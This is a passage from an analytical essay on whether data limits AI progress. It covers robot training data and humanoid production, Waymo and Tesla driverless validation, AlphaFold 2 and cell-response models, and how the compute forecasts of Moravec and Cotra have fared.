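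After one year, the first two paths would be three points apart, no more than the typical uncertainty in the next leading model's score. After two years, they would be six points apart. The developer would have to test its models with the same amount of compute per answer throughout, because longer thinking could hide a slowdown. It would also have to disclose how much compute its research used.

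## Do robots and driverless cars wait for data from the physical world?

Robotics comes closer to showing how a shortage of data affects AI than a slowdown in chip supply would, because some of the companies with the largest computing clusters also build robot models and have far less data to train them on than for their other models. A chip slowdown would show the effect of a shortage of computing power.

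Language models started with text that people had already written. The equivalent for a robot would be a record, taken many times a second, of what people saw and felt as they worked and exactly how their hands moved. Hardly anyone kept such records. A cooking video shows roughly where the hands went but not how hard they gripped the knife, and the view changes whenever the editor cuts to another camera. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, a news report on the robotics company Generalist, also compares robot data with the trillions of words on the internet.

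### Recording physical work

Robot developers have five main substitutes. The most direct is remote operation, in which a person steers a robot while its computer records the camera images and movements. The data fit that robot exactly, but Generalist says operators work slowly because they can't feel what the robot touches, often can't see it well and must cope with a delay.

Hand-held grippers let people collect data without a robot. The collector does the task with a gripper like the robot's, and software works out the gripper's position from camera images. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) used such grippers, and about 90% of the recordings were usable. The software sometimes lost track of the gripper near plain surfaces. Generalist's collectors wear similar pincers and had recorded over half a million hours by April 2026.

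People can also wear cameras while they work with their own hands. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that one project, Dyna-2, trained on a million hours of human video. If wages were $20 an hour, they would total $20 million, less than 0.3% of what Depue estimates AI developers pay data vendors in a year.

Simulation produces training data with computing instead of paid human work. NVIDIA used "world models", which generate video of what might happen next, to make training data for its robot model GR00T-N1. Epoch AI estimates that the largest of these world models took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about 20 times as much as GR00T-N1.

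Finally, robots that already do useful work can collect data from it, as Cursor's code editor does from programmers' reactions. Humanoid robots barely do this yet. Companies made only about 16,000 of them in 2025, mostly for research or marketing.

| Source | Main cost | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | A robot and an operator for every hour | Touch, and movement at normal human speed |
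| Hand-held or wearable grippers | Devices and wages | The robot's own arm, and anything that needs fingers |
| Cameras on workers | Cameras, wages and permission to film | Force, touch and exact hand positions |
| Simulation | Chips and programmers | Whatever the program gets wrong, often friction and soft materials |
| Working robots | Little extra once the robots pay for themselves | Tasks that robots can't do yet |

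### Whether chips are the limit

Epoch AI estimated that in August 2025, leading manipulation models, which control robots that handle objects, used about 1% as much training compute as the largest AI models in other fields. They used this little even counting the training of any language or image model they were built on. The most compute Epoch found for robot training alone was about 10^23 FLOP, about a five-thousandth of its estimate for Grok 4.

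Some of the strongest manipulation systems come from companies that also train much larger models, so those companies could have used more chips if they had expected that to help. Epoch thinks scarce data and limited robot hardware held the systems back. If so, robots could improve quickly once data became available, because the companies already have the chips.

The gap in compute doesn't by itself show that a lack of data is holding robots back. Epoch based that conclusion on conversations with robotics experts and on public commentary, and it couldn't estimate the compute of many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics. Robots also have to react many times a second, often using a small onboard computer, so a model the size of Grok 4 might run too slowly for a robot to catch a falling cup, however much data its developer had.

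Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that in November 2025 the company had 270,000 hours of data and was adding 10,000 a week. Its computers could process 6.85 years of recordings (about 60,000 hours) in a day of training, which is as much as the company was collecting in six weeks.

Generalist nevertheless declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data", partly because its model with one billion parameters stopped improving early, while models with six and seven billion continued to improve. A scaling law would predict this, since a developer with more data also needs a larger model. But a company that can process six weeks of data in a day could train a considerably larger model, so data probably remained the scarcer input.

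### Variety and repetition

An hour of data can be much more or less useful depending on where it comes from. Lin and colleagues tested this by training robots to pour water and to put a computer mouse on its pad. They recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects, then trained separate models on different numbers of objects and different shares of the demonstrations. They tested each model five times on each of eight objects that were not in its training data. Testers scored every step of the task, and the researchers converted the totals to a scale from 0 to 1.

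With eight training objects, the robots scored above 0.8 on new ones, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. Cutting the water-pouring demonstrations to one eighth clearly hurt performance when there were only eight objects, but made almost no difference with 32. Varying the places instead of the objects gave similar results, though the robots adapted less easily to new places.

Lin and colleagues recommended collecting data in about 32 places, with a different object and 50 demonstrations in each. They tried this on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both tasks in an afternoon, and the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in new places.

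If an afternoon is four hours, each task took eight hours of work, and 10,000 tasks would take 80,000 hours, less than a third of what Generalist had by late 2025. This estimate may make the data problem look too small compared with that of language models, because the tasks were short and each model could do only one of them. A robot that fails one time in ten would also be of little use in most jobs.

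This suggests that forecasters should count the places, objects and tasks in a dataset before they count its hours. Generalist also says that quality and variety matter more than volume. Its published results compare eight datasets without giving their sizes, so they don't show how much volume matters. The best and worst datasets differed by only about 4% to 5% in average prediction error.

### Larger datasets

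In 2026, several groups trained robot models on much more human video. *EgoScale* (2026) used between 1,000 and 20,000 hours and measured how well the model predicted people's hand movements in recordings it hadn't seen. The error closely followed this formula, with an R² of 0.9983:

error = a − b × ln(hours)

Each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same amount. *EgoScale* reports "no evidence of diminishing returns", which is true per doubling, but each added hour of data helps less than the one before. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as much new data. The trend must also flatten eventually, because the formula would otherwise give an error below zero.

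*Motus2* (2026) found the same pattern with up to 20,000 hours of video from paired cameras, which record depth. *HumanScale* (2026) found it with up to 5,000 hours, even after the models were trained further on robot data. Human video could do better than the same number of hours of robot recordings, although it shows human bodies instead of robot ones. The researchers attribute the steady gains to the variety of objects, skills and places in the video. If *EgoScale*'s formula also held for Dyna-2, going from 20,000 hours to a million would reduce the error about 1.3 times as much as going from 1,000 to 20,000 did.

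Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a better robot. Lin and colleagues found that a similar measure often failed to match performance on real robots, because a small mistake early in a task can put the robot in a position that its training data never covered. *EgoScale* therefore also tested real robots, which improved as the amount of video increased. Generalist also tested GEN-0 on real robots, using testers who didn't know which version of the model they were watching.

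Generalist's next model, GEN-1, produced the most impressive results. The company pretrained it without robot data, then trained it on about an hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns is good evidence that recordings of people help robots. The gain from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because Generalist roughly doubled its data but also used more compute, reinforcement learning and better methods. Generalist says other tasks haven't reached a 99% success rate, and that some would need a higher one. A robot that packs a phone every 15.5 seconds and fails 1% of the time would fail about once every 26 minutes.

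The developers ran all of these tests themselves. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes an independent alternative, in which evaluators at seven universities and research institutions compared seven general-purpose robot models in pairs. The evaluators chose their own tasks and settings for more than 600 comparisons, which makes it hard for a developer to prepare for the test. The results rank the models but don't show how much the training data contributed or whether any model is reliable enough to use.

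### When factories become the limit

A robot model also needs robots to run on. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines which parts would run out first if demand for humanoids surged. Most parts, such as cameras and batteries, are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if humanoid makers bought them all.

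That ceiling is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months and would reach the ceiling in about two and a half years at that pace. Denain and Rivière expect growth to slow, and project an annual rate of about 200,000 by the end of 2027. Until robots can do more useful work, a lack of customers will probably limit production before a shortage of gears does.

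If robots became useful enough for demand to surge at the end of 2027, makers would need new factories, which take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, so factory output would limit how quickly robots could take it over.

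The shortage of data would probably ease at about the same time. If 500,000 humanoids each worked 2,000 hours a year, they could record a billion hours of data a year, a thousand times as much as Dyna-2 used. Even the 16,000 made in 2025 could record 32 million hours a year if they had useful work to do. Developers therefore need collected data mainly to make the first robots good enough to sell.

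This order applies less well to robot arms. Manufacturers already make about 570,000 a year, and many warehouse and factory jobs don't require a humanoid or a dexterous hand. For those jobs, better software could spread long before anyone builds another gear factory.

### Waymo's miles and Tesla's

Driving is the longest-running test of whether data from the physical world limit AI. People already drive cars everywhere, all day, so a company can collect data by putting cameras and a computer in each car it sells. If the amount of data were the main limit, the company with the most miles of driving data should have been the first to run cars without drivers.

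Tesla has by far the most driving data. Its customers have driven billions of miles with its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software while remaining ready to take over. But Waymo, a sister company of Google, has far more driverless experience, with 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Tesla had driven nearly two million driverless miles by the end of September, according to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026). Waymo drives over four million miles a week, so it covers that distance in about half a week.

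Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxi services are both growing quickly. Waymo's total was 127 million fully autonomous miles as of September 2025 (CleanTechnica, 2025, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*), so it more than doubled in nine months. Waymo served 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month, it added nearly 250 square miles across five cities (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). By mid-November, Tesla ran a driverless service in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Its cars in the San Francisco area still carried a safety driver.

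Waymo's research suggests why raw miles are a poor guide to progress. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move over the next 11 seconds. They used 5.6 million miles of driving, a distance Waymo's fleet now covers in less than two weeks. They selected varied and interesting miles, all driven by trained safety drivers.

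The driving models' error fell as a power law as training compute grew, much as it does for language models. With ten times the compute, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and trained on 2.8 times as many examples. For a given amount of compute, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model, so it was trained on many more examples per parameter. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs a lot of driving data to learn rare situations on the road.

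They also tested whether better prediction led to better driving. In simulated 30-second trips, they counted a failure if the model caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures also fell as a power law as compute increased.

However, the error seemed to be approaching a floor. Some of it may be unavoidable, because nobody can be sure what a pedestrian will do. The researchers also gave the models a simplified description of each scene instead of the camera images, which may have left out something useful. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), which is independent of Waymo, found that models trained to imitate drivers nearly plateaued after about 20,000 scenes, so another million ordinary miles would probably add little beyond that point.

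### Other reasons why Waymo was first

Tesla and Waymo also use different sensors, so Tesla's late start doesn't prove that its miles were worthless. Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, as well as cameras and radar. Tesla relies on cameras, so its software has to judge distance from images. Lidar therefore improves the quality of each mile of data and leaves the model with less to learn. Tesla's service now runs without lidar, so lidar isn't necessary, at least in the areas Tesla has chosen.

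Those areas matter because a company can make driving easier by limiting where its cars go. Waymo's cars use only roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Tesla promised a car that could drive itself anywhere, but its driverless service also stays within fixed zones, keeps mainly to slower routes and mostly avoids highways. Tesla expects to let customers' own cars drive unsupervised within these zones in the second quarter of 2027. Owners with the older HW3 computer can't take part, however many miles they have driven, because that computer can't run the driverless software.

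Regulation explains the difference between Tesla and Waymo in California, where Tesla has to keep a safety driver in the car, but not in Texas, where both companies may operate without one. Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) reports that Tesla had about 50 vehicles in Austin in June 2026, while Waymo had more than 250.

Validation, the work of showing that a car is safe enough, is probably the best explanation for why Tesla's supervised miles helped it so little. In Waymo's cities, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury per million miles. A company whose cars had no such crashes would still need about 14 million driverless miles (3/0.21) to show with 95% confidence that their rate was lower. Supervised miles can't replace driverless miles, because the person at the wheel prevents some of the crashes that the company needs to count.

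Waymo passed that point long ago and reports a rate of 0.01. That figure comes from the company's own analysis, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes the institute's comparison of 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, though it did worse than human drivers in Austin. Tesla's two million miles are too few to show much about serious injuries, even if its cars are very safe.

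There are only two companies to compare, and they differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each cause contributed. But Tesla collected billions of supervised miles and was not the first to operate without drivers, which rules out the simplest forecast, that the company with the most driving data would be first.

### Early signs of driverless service

The disengagement rate, or how often a person has to take over, is the natural measure to watch before a company removes the driver. For years, California required companies testing with safety drivers to report it. The rate should fall before driverless service begins, but a company can also lower it by choosing easier roads.

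Takeovers also vary in importance. Suppose safety drivers take over once every 10,000 miles. If one takeover in 20 prevents an injury, the car would injure someone about five times per million miles without safety drivers, which is worse than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in Waymo's cities. If only one in 100 does, the car would injure someone about once per million miles, which is much safer than human drivers. To tell these cases apart, a company has to replay each takeover in simulation and see what the car would have done.

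Driverless miles and paid rides have been more useful because a company can't produce them without trusting its software. The Insurance Institute's data on driverless Waymos start in 2021, years before the service was large. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reported that paid rides grew from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that they might reach a million by early 2026. According to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, they reached 500,000 in March 2026, so growth continued, as the early numbers indicated, but more slowly than eWeek had suggested it might.

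Rides are a better measure of useful work than miles. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to show that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger.

Outside tracking of Tesla's robotaxis was more reliable than the company's promises. Elon Musk had said safety drivers would be gone by the end of 2025. In August 2026, a public tracking site found that all 170 of the Austin rides it followed over two weeks were driverless, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). Such counts can still mislead, because people had been driving some of the earlier "driverless" cars remotely.

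Vehicle registrations can also give some warning. Tesla's vehicles on Texas' public register of automated vehicles rose from 42 in late May to 1,302 on 10 November, just ahead of Waymo's, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). But a registered car may be parked or still in testing. At the end of September, Tesla's total driverless mileage was less than 1% of Waymo's.

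Each of these measures has a rough equivalent for robots.

| Cars | Robots |
|---|---|
| Supervised miles | Hours of recorded demonstrations |
| Takeovers per mile | Times a person has to step in per hour of work |
| Driverless miles | Hours of paid work with nobody watching |
| Paid rides | Finished tasks that customers pay for |
| Time needed to open a new city | Hours of robot data needed for a new task |
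| Injuries compared with human drivers | Damage, defects and injuries compared with human workers |

Most published robot figures belong in the first row, which was the least informative row for cars. Generalist's figure of one hour of robot data per task belongs in the fifth row. A drop in that figure to a few minutes would be a much better sign of progress than another million hours of video, because each new customer would then cost very little to serve.

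Robots may not have to wait as long for validation as driverless cars have. A dropped box rarely hurts anyone, and a customer can measure a failure rate of 1% in a few days of packing. A warehouse can also start with one attendant for every few robots and add robots as they need less help, whereas a taxi with a safety driver saves no labour. The number of robots each attendant can look after would therefore be a good early indicator of progress in warehouses. It would be a weaker guide to safety in homes with small children, where serious accidents might be too rare to show up until many thousands of robots were in use.

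## Does AI in biology wait for new laboratory measurements?

Robot developers had to start recording physical work almost from nothing, but biologists had been adding protein shapes to a public archive for decades before AI could make good use of them. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory takes months or years. Biologists deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which held the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins when DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts shapes from amino acid sequences. Experiments had still covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*.

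### What came before AlphaFold 2

Protein sequences are much easier to collect than protein shapes. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a database of 2.2 billion sequences, sorted into about 66 million families of related proteins. The sequences contain clues about shape because, when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. Amino acids that change together across many related proteins are therefore probably close to each other.

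Biologists also had a good test in CASP, a contest that has run since 1994. Entrants predict protein shapes that laboratories have not yet made public, so nobody can tune a program to the answers. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement until 2016, with difficult proteins remaining out of reach. In 2018 the first AlphaFold scored 52.8 in the hardest category, against 36.6 for the next group, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

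AlphaFold 2 keeps one table of related sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and its network repeatedly passes information between the two. It also processes the pairs in groups of three, because the distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A can't be 20 from C. Another part of the network turns the table of pairs into positions in space, and the program runs the result through the network several more times to refine it.

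DeepMind also got more out of the PDB by training on the model's own predictions. It trained a first version on the PDB, used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins, and kept the confident predictions. It then trained a new version from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from those predictions and 25% from the PDB.

### Whether the data gave away the date

The Protein Data Bank grew steadily before and after AlphaFold 2's breakthrough in 2020, so its growth would not have helped anyone predict the year. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 only on structures released by the end of April 2018, and most of the sequences in its largest database came from 2017 releases. Nearly all the data therefore existed when the first, much weaker AlphaFold competed in 2018.

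Recent growth in sequence data doesn't explain the jump either. Jumper and colleagues tried leaving out two large collections that include sequences from soil, seawater and other environments. Removing either one lowered average accuracy by less than a point on a 100-point scale, while removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, mostly because of a small number of proteins with few known relatives.

Chips weren't scarce. AlphaFold 2's main training run used 128 of Google's TPU cores for about 11 days, which even at full speed would have been less than 10^22 FLOP, under a fiftieth of what Chinchilla used. Once DeepMind had published the method, others could nearly match AlphaFold 2's results with public data. *OpenProteinSet* reports that a copy called OpenFold scored 73.8 on a later set of CASP proteins, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2, though OpenFold's developers used AlphaFold 2 to generate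 some of the training data.

So the missing input between 2018 and 2020 was mostly a better method, as Forethought's argument about software would suggest. The best early sign came from CASP, where the first AlphaFold broke a long trend of slow improvement two years before AlphaFold 2 succeeded. The data were more useful for predicting which field would advance. In 2016, a forecaster could have named protein structure as a likely early success, though not when it would come, because few other problems in biology had such a large archive of answers and a blind test.

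AlphaFold 2 also tends to do badly where the archive has gaps. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes an experiment in which researchers retrained the network without proteins' alternative shapes. The retrained network correctly predicted 57% of the missing shapes, mostly those that differed modestly from the known shape, but systematically failed on proteins that switch between two very different shapes.

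### Predicting how a cell will respond

Biologists also want to predict what happens inside a cell when they change one of its genes. They can measure how active each gene is by counting its RNA molecules, the working copies a cell makes of its genes. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, they can turn one gene up or down and see how the others respond. Several groups have trained "foundation models" on data from millions of cells, much as developers train language models on text, hoping to predict the results of experiments nobody had done.

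In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with very simple formulas. They used data from experiments in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested their predictions on the remaining pairs, using five different random splits.

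One formula just adds the two separate effects:

activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity

Activity is measured on a logarithmic scale. If a gene's activity is normally 5, rises to 6 when A is turned up and falls to 4.5 when B is turned up, the formula predicts 5.5 when both are turned up. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula, which uses no data on pairs. They were also no better at identifying pairs with surprising joint effects than a rule that always predicts no change.

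None of the models consistently beat the average response across the training experiments when predicting the effect of changing a single gene that those experiments had not changed. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes a simple mistake less likely. But the comparison used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

In the study, a simple linear model did better than every other method when it could use data from experiments that changed genes in a different cell line. Pretraining on large atlases of undisturbed cells helped very little. A forecaster who counted all cells equally would have missed this difference in how useful the data were.

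Other groups have found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), who work at Pfizer, beat the best deep-learning models with a simple method in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as established models on ten datasets. In 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported a similar result on four more datasets.

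Critics reply that the usual error measures are badly calibrated, according to Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026). They have a point, because most genes barely react to any one change, so a formula that predicts the average gets most of them right without capturing anything specific to the experiment. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several newer studies that looked for measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

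### Larger datasets and newer models

Biologists have responded by measuring many more disturbed cells. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, launched a public atlas of over 300 million cells. It includes Tahoe-100M, a dataset of about 100 million cells exposed to drugs. Tahoe Therapeutics, which made the dataset, says users had downloaded it more than 250,000 times by early 2026.

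Arc also started a yearly contest modelled partly on CASP. In 2025, teams predicted the effects of turning down genes in human embryonic stem cells, and Arc gave them training examples from the same kind of cell. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models didn't yet consistently beat naive formulas, and that almost all did worse than the baseline on average error. The winners combined deep learning with ordinary statistics. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a regression model from 1970 came 15th. Teams also found they could raise one of the scores just by making all their predicted changes larger.

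The 2026 contest was harder because teams had to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes in three cell lines for which they had data only on the normal state. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese press article, reports that 298 of the 300 genes already appeared in experiments on other cells. The top five teams all started from those measured responses and adjusted them for the new cells.

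Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won with 0.4399 points. The next six teams scored between 0.3150 and 0.3348. Illumina's win looks like strong evidence that data matters, since the company could draw on its own collection of experiments in more than 200 cell lines, though second place went to two independent researchers who spent much of their effort reconciling 222 public datasets. They finished ahead of a company that had trained on 37 million cells, including private data. Illumina has since released a version of its algorithm, and running it on the second-place team's public data would show how much of Illumina's lead came from its private data.

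Even the best models missed much of the difference between cells. When the same gene is turned down in two cell lines, the two real responses have a similarity of about 0.55, but the leading models predicted responses with similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. Illumina's model typically predicted that about 500 genes would change noticeably, while real experiments in the validation round showed 22 to 44. David Burke, an Arc adviser, said that the models don't yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

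Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* made the strongest claim of improvement a week later, announcing a model trained on 564 million cells that beat the average response on all 32 of the company's tests. According to preprint figures reported in MeteoWeb's *CellGemma di Google DeepMind* (2026), CellGemma captured 49% of the signal that a model could have captured, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

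If those figures hold up, cell models have passed a test they were failing in 2025. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from data, because the developers also changed the task by training CellGemma to predict only how a response differs from the average. The average is also an easier baseline to beat than a measured response from another cell line, which the leading teams in Arc's contest used as their starting point. Entering CellGemma in the 2027 contest would be a useful test.

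### Why more cells may not help

Counting the RNA in a cell is imprecise. If a cell contains four RNA molecules from a gene and the equipment has a 30% chance of catching each one, it will miss all four 24% of the time (0.7^4), and the gene will look inactive. Averaging over a thousand cells gives a good estimate of the gene's typical activity, but it doesn't show which cells had actually switched the gene off. That matters if a drug kills most of a tumour but a few resistant cells survive.

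Cellular Intelligence, a biotechnology company whose co-founder co-led the research, reports a study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels. Performance changed with the logarithm of the noise. Many current methods catch fewer than half of a cell's RNA molecules, and for single-cell work, better measurements may help more than additional ones. Models of protein sequences still performed well with normal sequencing errors. This is another reason success with proteins is a poor guide to how soon cell models will do as well.

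Noise also makes models look worse than they are. Arc Institute points out that random variation in the raw counts may make it very hard for a model to get a lower average error than a simple average does, even if the model has learned some real biology.

A large dataset can also cover very few situations. A million more cells from one cancer line would add little information about neurons. Tahoe Therapeutics seems to be prioritizing variety in its next dataset, which will have over 120 million cells, only about a fifth more than Tahoe-100M, but more than four times as many conditions. It will cover 225,000 combinations of drug and patient, with about 530 cells for each. Some gaps will be difficult to fill however much is spent. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) notes that many important cells don't survive or behave normally outside the body.

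The most serious gap for medicine is that these datasets mostly record RNA, which doesn't show whether a patient's tumour shrank or a drug damaged the liver. A drug company could have a model that predicts RNA perfectly and still not know which compound to test in people. The PDB, by contrast, contains exactly what AlphaFold 2 predicts, a protein's shape.

### Finished experiments and announced capacity

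Funders have promised far more data than laboratories have delivered. Illumina is still generating its Billion Cell Atlas, which is separate from the Billion Cells Project that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative announced in 2025. Both projects have a target of a billion cells, but developers can train models only on the cells that laboratories have already measured.

Funding commitments precede usable data by even longer. In April 2026 Biohub (2026), a research organisation funded by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, committed $500 million over five years to data for cell models. By October the total had reached $1.8 billion, according to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026). That includes Biohub's $500 million, another $500 million from the US Department of Energy, and $300 million from Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs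 and Meta. The remaining $500 million seems to be the value of earlier federal research whose data the National Institutes of Health will contribute, so new spending would be about $1.3 billion. Much of Biohub's share will go to inventing better instruments, which won't produce large datasets immediately.

Automated laboratories, where robots prepare samples and software may choose the next experiment, could shorten the wait for new measurements. Robots can work all night and handle many samples at once, though they can't make cells grow faster. The useful measure is the number of completed experiments that passed quality checks and covered new conditions. Companies more often advertise what they own. Inductive (2026), which builds AI for drug chemistry, lists robots among its resources but doesn't say in its announcement how many experiments they have completed.

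### Signs of progress before a new drug

AI's results on blind chemistry tests should improve first. Inductive won a contest to predict how strongly 750 compounds would block the enzymes that break down most drugs. Blocking these enzymes can cause dangerous drug interactions. The organisers withheld the measurements until the end, and more than 270 entrants took part, so the win is good evidence that Inductive's model is better than its rivals. The company's announcement doesn't give the size of the model's errors, which chemists would need to know to judge whether they could skip any experiments.

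The next sign would be a higher share of AI designs that work when a laboratory makes them. In an antibody contest whose full results came out in 2026, independent laboratories tested 511 designs from 29 organisations. The winner, Aureka (2026), says its best antibody bound its target about 2,000 times as tightly as the original. The target was part of the coronavirus spike protein, one of the most studied proteins. Similar success on a target with little public data would be better evidence of how widely the method works.

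CellGemma's developers used it to predict RNA and also to look for drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a certain protein, so that engineered immune cells could recognise them. Several of the drugs worked, and the immune cells then killed tumour cells that they couldn't kill without the drugs. Google DeepMind didn't report how many drugs picked by a specialist would have done the same. A series of such experiments that included this comparison would be one of the best early measures of whether cell models save researchers work.

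After that, forecasters have to wait for clinical trials. Developing a drug takes over ten years, according to GenBio AI, which sells cell models, so a drug whose development begins in December 2026 would normally reach patients after 2036. Better models could shorten the search for a compound, but a trial that measures survival after three years still needs those three years, plus the time to recruit patients.

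Even then, the first results will be hard to interpret. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail. If AI doubled the success rate to 20%, about four of the first 20 AI-designed drugs would succeed instead of two. But even if AI made no difference, four or more would succeed by chance 13% of the time. Harmful side effects often appear in the first, small safety trials, so a drop in failures from side effects could be visible years before anyone could count approvals.

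## How forecasts from inputs have turned out, and what outsiders can see

Clinical trials will take years to show whether AI has helped drug developers, but some forecasts based on computing power are already old enough to check. These forecasts predict both the input, such as how much computing a dollar will buy in 2030, and how much capability a given amount of that input will bring. Each prediction needs to be checked separately, because a forecaster can be right about chips and still wrong about AI.

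### Moravec and the speed of the brain

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need to perform about 10 trillion operations per second to match a human brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. He also wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028, though readers disagree over whether he meant intelligence or only hardware.

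The hardware came early, with graphics cards costing under $1,000 passing 10 trillion operations per second in the late 2010s. A single H100 is about 100 times as fast as that. Human-level AI didn't arrive with this hardware, so the mistake was in assuming that it would. The speed needed to run a mind is a poor guide to how much computing and data it takes to train one. Moravec's defenders reply that he expected cheap hardware to allow serious research to begin, and results to come later. That fits the history better, but it leaves out how long the research would take, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

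### Cotra's 2020 report

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the industrial revolution. She estimated the computing it would need from several comparisons with brains and evolution. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, she then multiplied three trends to find out when that much would be available:

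effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Her median date was about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her growth rates, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update, with Epoch AI's data. The comparison comes from John Crox's 2025 report card. The expected figure for training compute below comes from dividing the other two.

| Growth per year | Expected | Actual |
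|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Over five years, the expected rate would multiply effective compute by about 600, and the actual rate by about 140,000. Reaching the larger figure at the expected rate would have taken more than nine years. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between the two rates. If training compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI now estimates for frontier language models, algorithms account for about three-fifths.

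Cotra forecast spending and chip prices well, and so anticipated the boom in data centres. For algorithms, she relied mainly on a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain per year. She then assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. Even a 1.7-fold annual gain would have been too low. Astral Codex Ten explains that the image task was easy and had little room left for improvement, while methods for the hardest tasks were improving much faster. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

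Treating algorithms as a separate factor may also have been a mistake. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, faster growth in compute caused some of the algorithmic progress she missed.

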